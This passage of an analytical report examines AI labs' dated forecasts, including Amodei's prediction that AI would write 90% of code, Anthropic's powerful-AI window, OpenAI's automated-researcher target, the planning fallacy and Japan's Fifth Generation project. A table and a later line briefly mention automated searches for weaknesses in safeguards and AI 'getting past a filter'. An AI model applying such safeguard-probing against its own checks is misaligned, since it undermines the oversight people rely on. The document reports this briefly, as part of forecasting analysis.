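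Anthropic's later figures support Redwood's conclusion. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* reports the company's claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In June, Amodei wrote that AI was producing "most of the code at major AI companies". If Claude had already been writing 90% of Anthropic's code the previous October, the company would probably have given a higher figure than 80% for May. The October claim may have been true of some teams, or of a count that included code Anthropic never merged.

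The answer also changes if one counts a few enthusiastic users. Garry Tan, who heads the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95% of the code at roughly a quarter of the companies in its Winter 2025 group (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*). In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

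| Whose code | Share written by AI | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | About 40% in autumn 2025, by Claude's estimate | No |
| Everyone's, in production | 20–25% in autumn 2025, by Claude's estimate | No |
| A quarter of Y Combinator's Winter 2025 startups | At least 95% | Yes |
| Anthropic's merged code | Over 80% in May 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| Boris Cherny's | 100% by January 2026 | Unknown |

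Amodei made the prediction while talking about jobs, so it most naturally covers the code that companies in general pay people to write. He was badly wrong on that reading, and wrong about the date even on the generous one. But anyone who concluded in September 2025 that AI would remain a minor tool at Anthropic would soon have been wrong too.

His prediction also meant less for jobs than it seemed to. He later said that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more. Redwood guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with little value. Kwa suggested that AI may speed people up more than 20-fold on code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that this code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

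Suppose engineers write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines that are each worth a tenth as much. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the value of the day's work has risen only from 100 to 190. With Kwa's range of values, the total would be between 145 and 280. A lab that used AI's share of code as a milestone could reach it on time and still get much less help with its research than it planned for.

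### Where Anthropic's date for powerful AI stands

Anthropic forecast powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and that period has now begun. The deadline in Greenblatt's test is the end of June 2027. Since September, the company doesn't appear to have withdrawn the forecast or repeated it in its original form. In October, its safety roadmap made the narrower claim that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027".

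Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, recently gave a later date. He expected "broadly superhuman AI" at roughly the end of 2027, by which he meant systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field. The Free Press Journal reports that this was his personal forecast, not the company's position. His standard is probably a little harder to meet than Anthropic's, so the two dates don't necessarily conflict.

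| Part of the definition | Evidence by December 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Matches Nobel laureates in most fields | Major results in mathematics, weak writing | Disputed |
| Uses every interface a digital worker has | Agents run on their own computers and take phone calls | Largely met |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | At least 16 hours at 50% success in METR's tests | Met for hours, unmet for weeks |
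| Controls laboratory equipment and robots | Little public evidence | Unclear |
| Runs as millions of copies | Amodei expected large enough clusters by about 2027 | Not shown |

Anthropic's best evidence comes from mathematics. In the essay that defined powerful AI, Amodei wrote that it could, for example, prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

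If the proof holds up, Claude has contributed to one of the most important results in mathematics. But a person also worked on it, and someone would have to establish how much each contributed before using it as evidence that AI can do such work alone. The same newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing, so Amodei's other example, writing good novels, seems a long way off. A critic could fairly reply that a system can match laureates in most fields without being a good novelist.

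The requirement to work alone for weeks is a bigger obstacle. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "led" rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. At that rate, it would reach roughly 68% by the end of June 2027, while Greenblatt's test requires virtually all of it, without a supervisor.

The share could rise faster than that, given the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but added, "We also might not." The end of that year would still be several months after Anthropic's window closes.

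Anthropic will therefore probably miss its date under the full definition. People may not agree that it missed, because a company that has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis can reasonably argue that it has powerful AI in some fields. Anthropic didn't specify in its original forecast how many fields count as "most", or who would decide.

### Whether OpenAI still plans on March 2028

OpenAI repeated its March 2028 date for the automated researcher on 6 September 2026, in the post where it declared the research intern finished. It doesn't appear to have moved or dropped the date since. The main findings of its November report give no date for the automated researcher. OpenAI wrote there that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI", but this doesn't withdraw its target of a supervised researcher.

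Altman now speaks more confidently about the date that OpenAI says it met. At the company's developer conference on 29 September, he said OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the intern goal within 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). In October 2025, he had called it a goal and warned that the company might "totally fail" to reach it. If a lab describes the dates it meets as predictions and the dates it misses as ambitious goals, its forecasting record will look better than it is.

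Tejal Patwardhan, who leads research on post-training at OpenAI, said at the same event that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without help. That is close to the 35% in the November report, and it leaves a lot to do before March 2028. OpenAI has 15 months until then, more than the 11 it gave itself for the intern, but the automated researcher is a much bigger step.

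### Dates that came early

Several AI forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so a list of only missed dates would wrongly suggest that forecasters are always too optimistic.

| Statement | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| OpenAI: research intern | September 2026 | On time under a loose definition |
| Greenblatt: time horizon of about 16 hours | End of 2026 | Months early |
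| Anthropic: automated search for weaknesses in safeguards | January 2027 | Almost three months early |
| OpenAI: AI makes more significant discoveries | 2028 and beyond | Apparently over a year early, in mathematics |

In November 2025, OpenAI forecast only very small discoveries for 2026. By September 2026, according to Patwardhan, its models had helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems open for decades, and the Riemann hypothesis followed. A government that had used OpenAI's forecast to decide when to prepare would have started too late.

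These are only five cases, and they aren't a random sample. Still, the results that came early were in work with a clear test of success, such as solving a mathematical problem or getting past a filter. The clearest miss involved a change that thousands of companies would have had to make. This evidence suggests that a lab should worry less about whether its model will pass a test by the date and more about how long the rest of the work will take.

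### Why dates slip

Psychologists have a name for one cause of late projects. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called it the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when one knows that similar projects ran late. People tend to imagine the steps of the project going well, and overlook how many different things could delay it. If a project has five steps and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is

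0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A planner who considers each step separately sees that it will probably go well, even though the project as a whole will probably be late.

Kahneman's remedy was to set aside a project's details and ask how long comparable projects took. Labs already do something like this when they extrapolate METR's trend, because the trend shows what past models achieved. But when they turn a time horizon into a milestone, they have no comparable projects from which to learn how long the last part takes, because nobody has built an automated researcher before.

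The planning fallacy also can't explain forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt was judging other people's work, so he had no project of his own to be optimistic about. Amodei's prediction about code doesn't fit perfectly either, since it depended largely on how quickly other companies would adopt AI.

A better explanation for many delays is that automation speeds up only part of a job. Suppose a fraction p of a project is coding, and AI makes coding s times as fast. The project then takes

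T = (1 − p) + p/s

of its original time. If a 12-month project includes four months of coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 8.4 months. If AI makes coding ten times faster again, the project takes just over eight. The remaining time goes on training runs, decisions and checking, and a lab that expected coding agents to shorten the whole project tenfold would miss its date by a wide margin.

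The tasks that agents do badly also limit what they can do alone. TechRadar reports that between August and October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. If a project needs one task of each kind and the results are independent, an agent would complete all three without help about 17% of the time. Perfecting its communication would raise that to 25%, while perfecting its infrastructure work would raise it to 40%. A lab that makes the easiest improvements first can therefore report better averages every month while getting only slightly closer to the milestone.

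Some delays come from outside the lab. Amodei has written, "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust." Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, took this as a reminder that even superintelligent AI can't get around physical bottlenecks. Lin similarly argues that AI could replace manual work on a large scale only after companies had designed better robots and built billions of them.

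A lab can also delay a milestone on purpose. Lin thinks AI companies should slow their research to about a quarter of its present pace to leave more time for safety testing. If his forecast of 1.3 years at the present pace is right, superhuman AI would then take about 5.2 years and arrive around the end of 2031. Outsiders should judge a deliberate delay differently from one caused by poor planning, and a lab that wants them to do so should announce the delay before the date has passed.

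### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, long before the current AI labs existed, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project and gave it ten years. The project aimed to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. Its design relied on machines that ran many processors at once and on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

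By 1992, after spending about $400 million, the researchers had built parallel machines that ran logic programs very quickly, but not computers that reasoned or conversed like people. Few companies wanted the machines, because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper and ran the software that businesses already used. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone who wanted it.

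The project came closest to its goals for hardware that engineers could specify in advance. It missed the broader capabilities because nobody knew in 1982 how to produce them, and a ten-year commitment to logic programming made it hard to switch to something better. OpenAI and Anthropic face less of this risk because they release new models every few months and quickly learn from customers whether the models are useful. But both still depend largely on one approach, training very large neural networks, and they have signed compute contracts on the assumption that it will continue to work.

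The project failed, but its announcement had already affected research abroad. The United States and Britain both expanded their own research on advanced computing in the 1980s, partly because they feared that Japan would succeed. A dated milestone can therefore change what rivals do years before anyone knows whether it will be met. OpenAI's 2028 target could lead its competitors to hurry and spend less time on safety, and they couldn't recover that time if OpenAI missed the target.

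### What a missed date costs

Missing a date has so far done labs little harm. By November 2026 Amodei's prediction about code had been overdue for more than a year, and Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion from the public. Altman had openly said that OpenAI missed earlier goals "miserably", and the company's revenue kept growing. Investors may have applied a discount that outsiders can't see. But they were buying shares in a business with fast-growing sales, and would probably have cared more about a bad quarter than a late milestone.

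A lab can also benefit from publishing a date well before missing it could do any harm. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, notes that OpenAI published its June plan, which included the March 2028 date, on the day it confidentially filed a draft prospectus. The outlet adds that OpenAI tends to release a grand vision alongside each major commercial step. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the date to please investors. But a company that sells shares in 2027 on the strength of a 2028 target will already have the investors' money if it misses the target.

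A lab that bought compute on the expectation of meeting the date could lose far more, though Anthropic has limited this risk by basing its purchases mainly on expected revenue. Staff could also lose faith in a plan after repeated delays, but there is little public evidence that this has happened at either company.

Missed dates may hurt governments and the public more than they hurt the labs. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it had been hard to convince most policymakers that AI needed more than a hands-off approach. An official who remembers that AI was supposed to write 90% of code by September 2025 has some reason to ignore Amodei's next warning. Yet within eight months of that deadline, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and models had become a serious cybersecurity risk. An official who had stopped preparing because of the missed date would have been unready for both.
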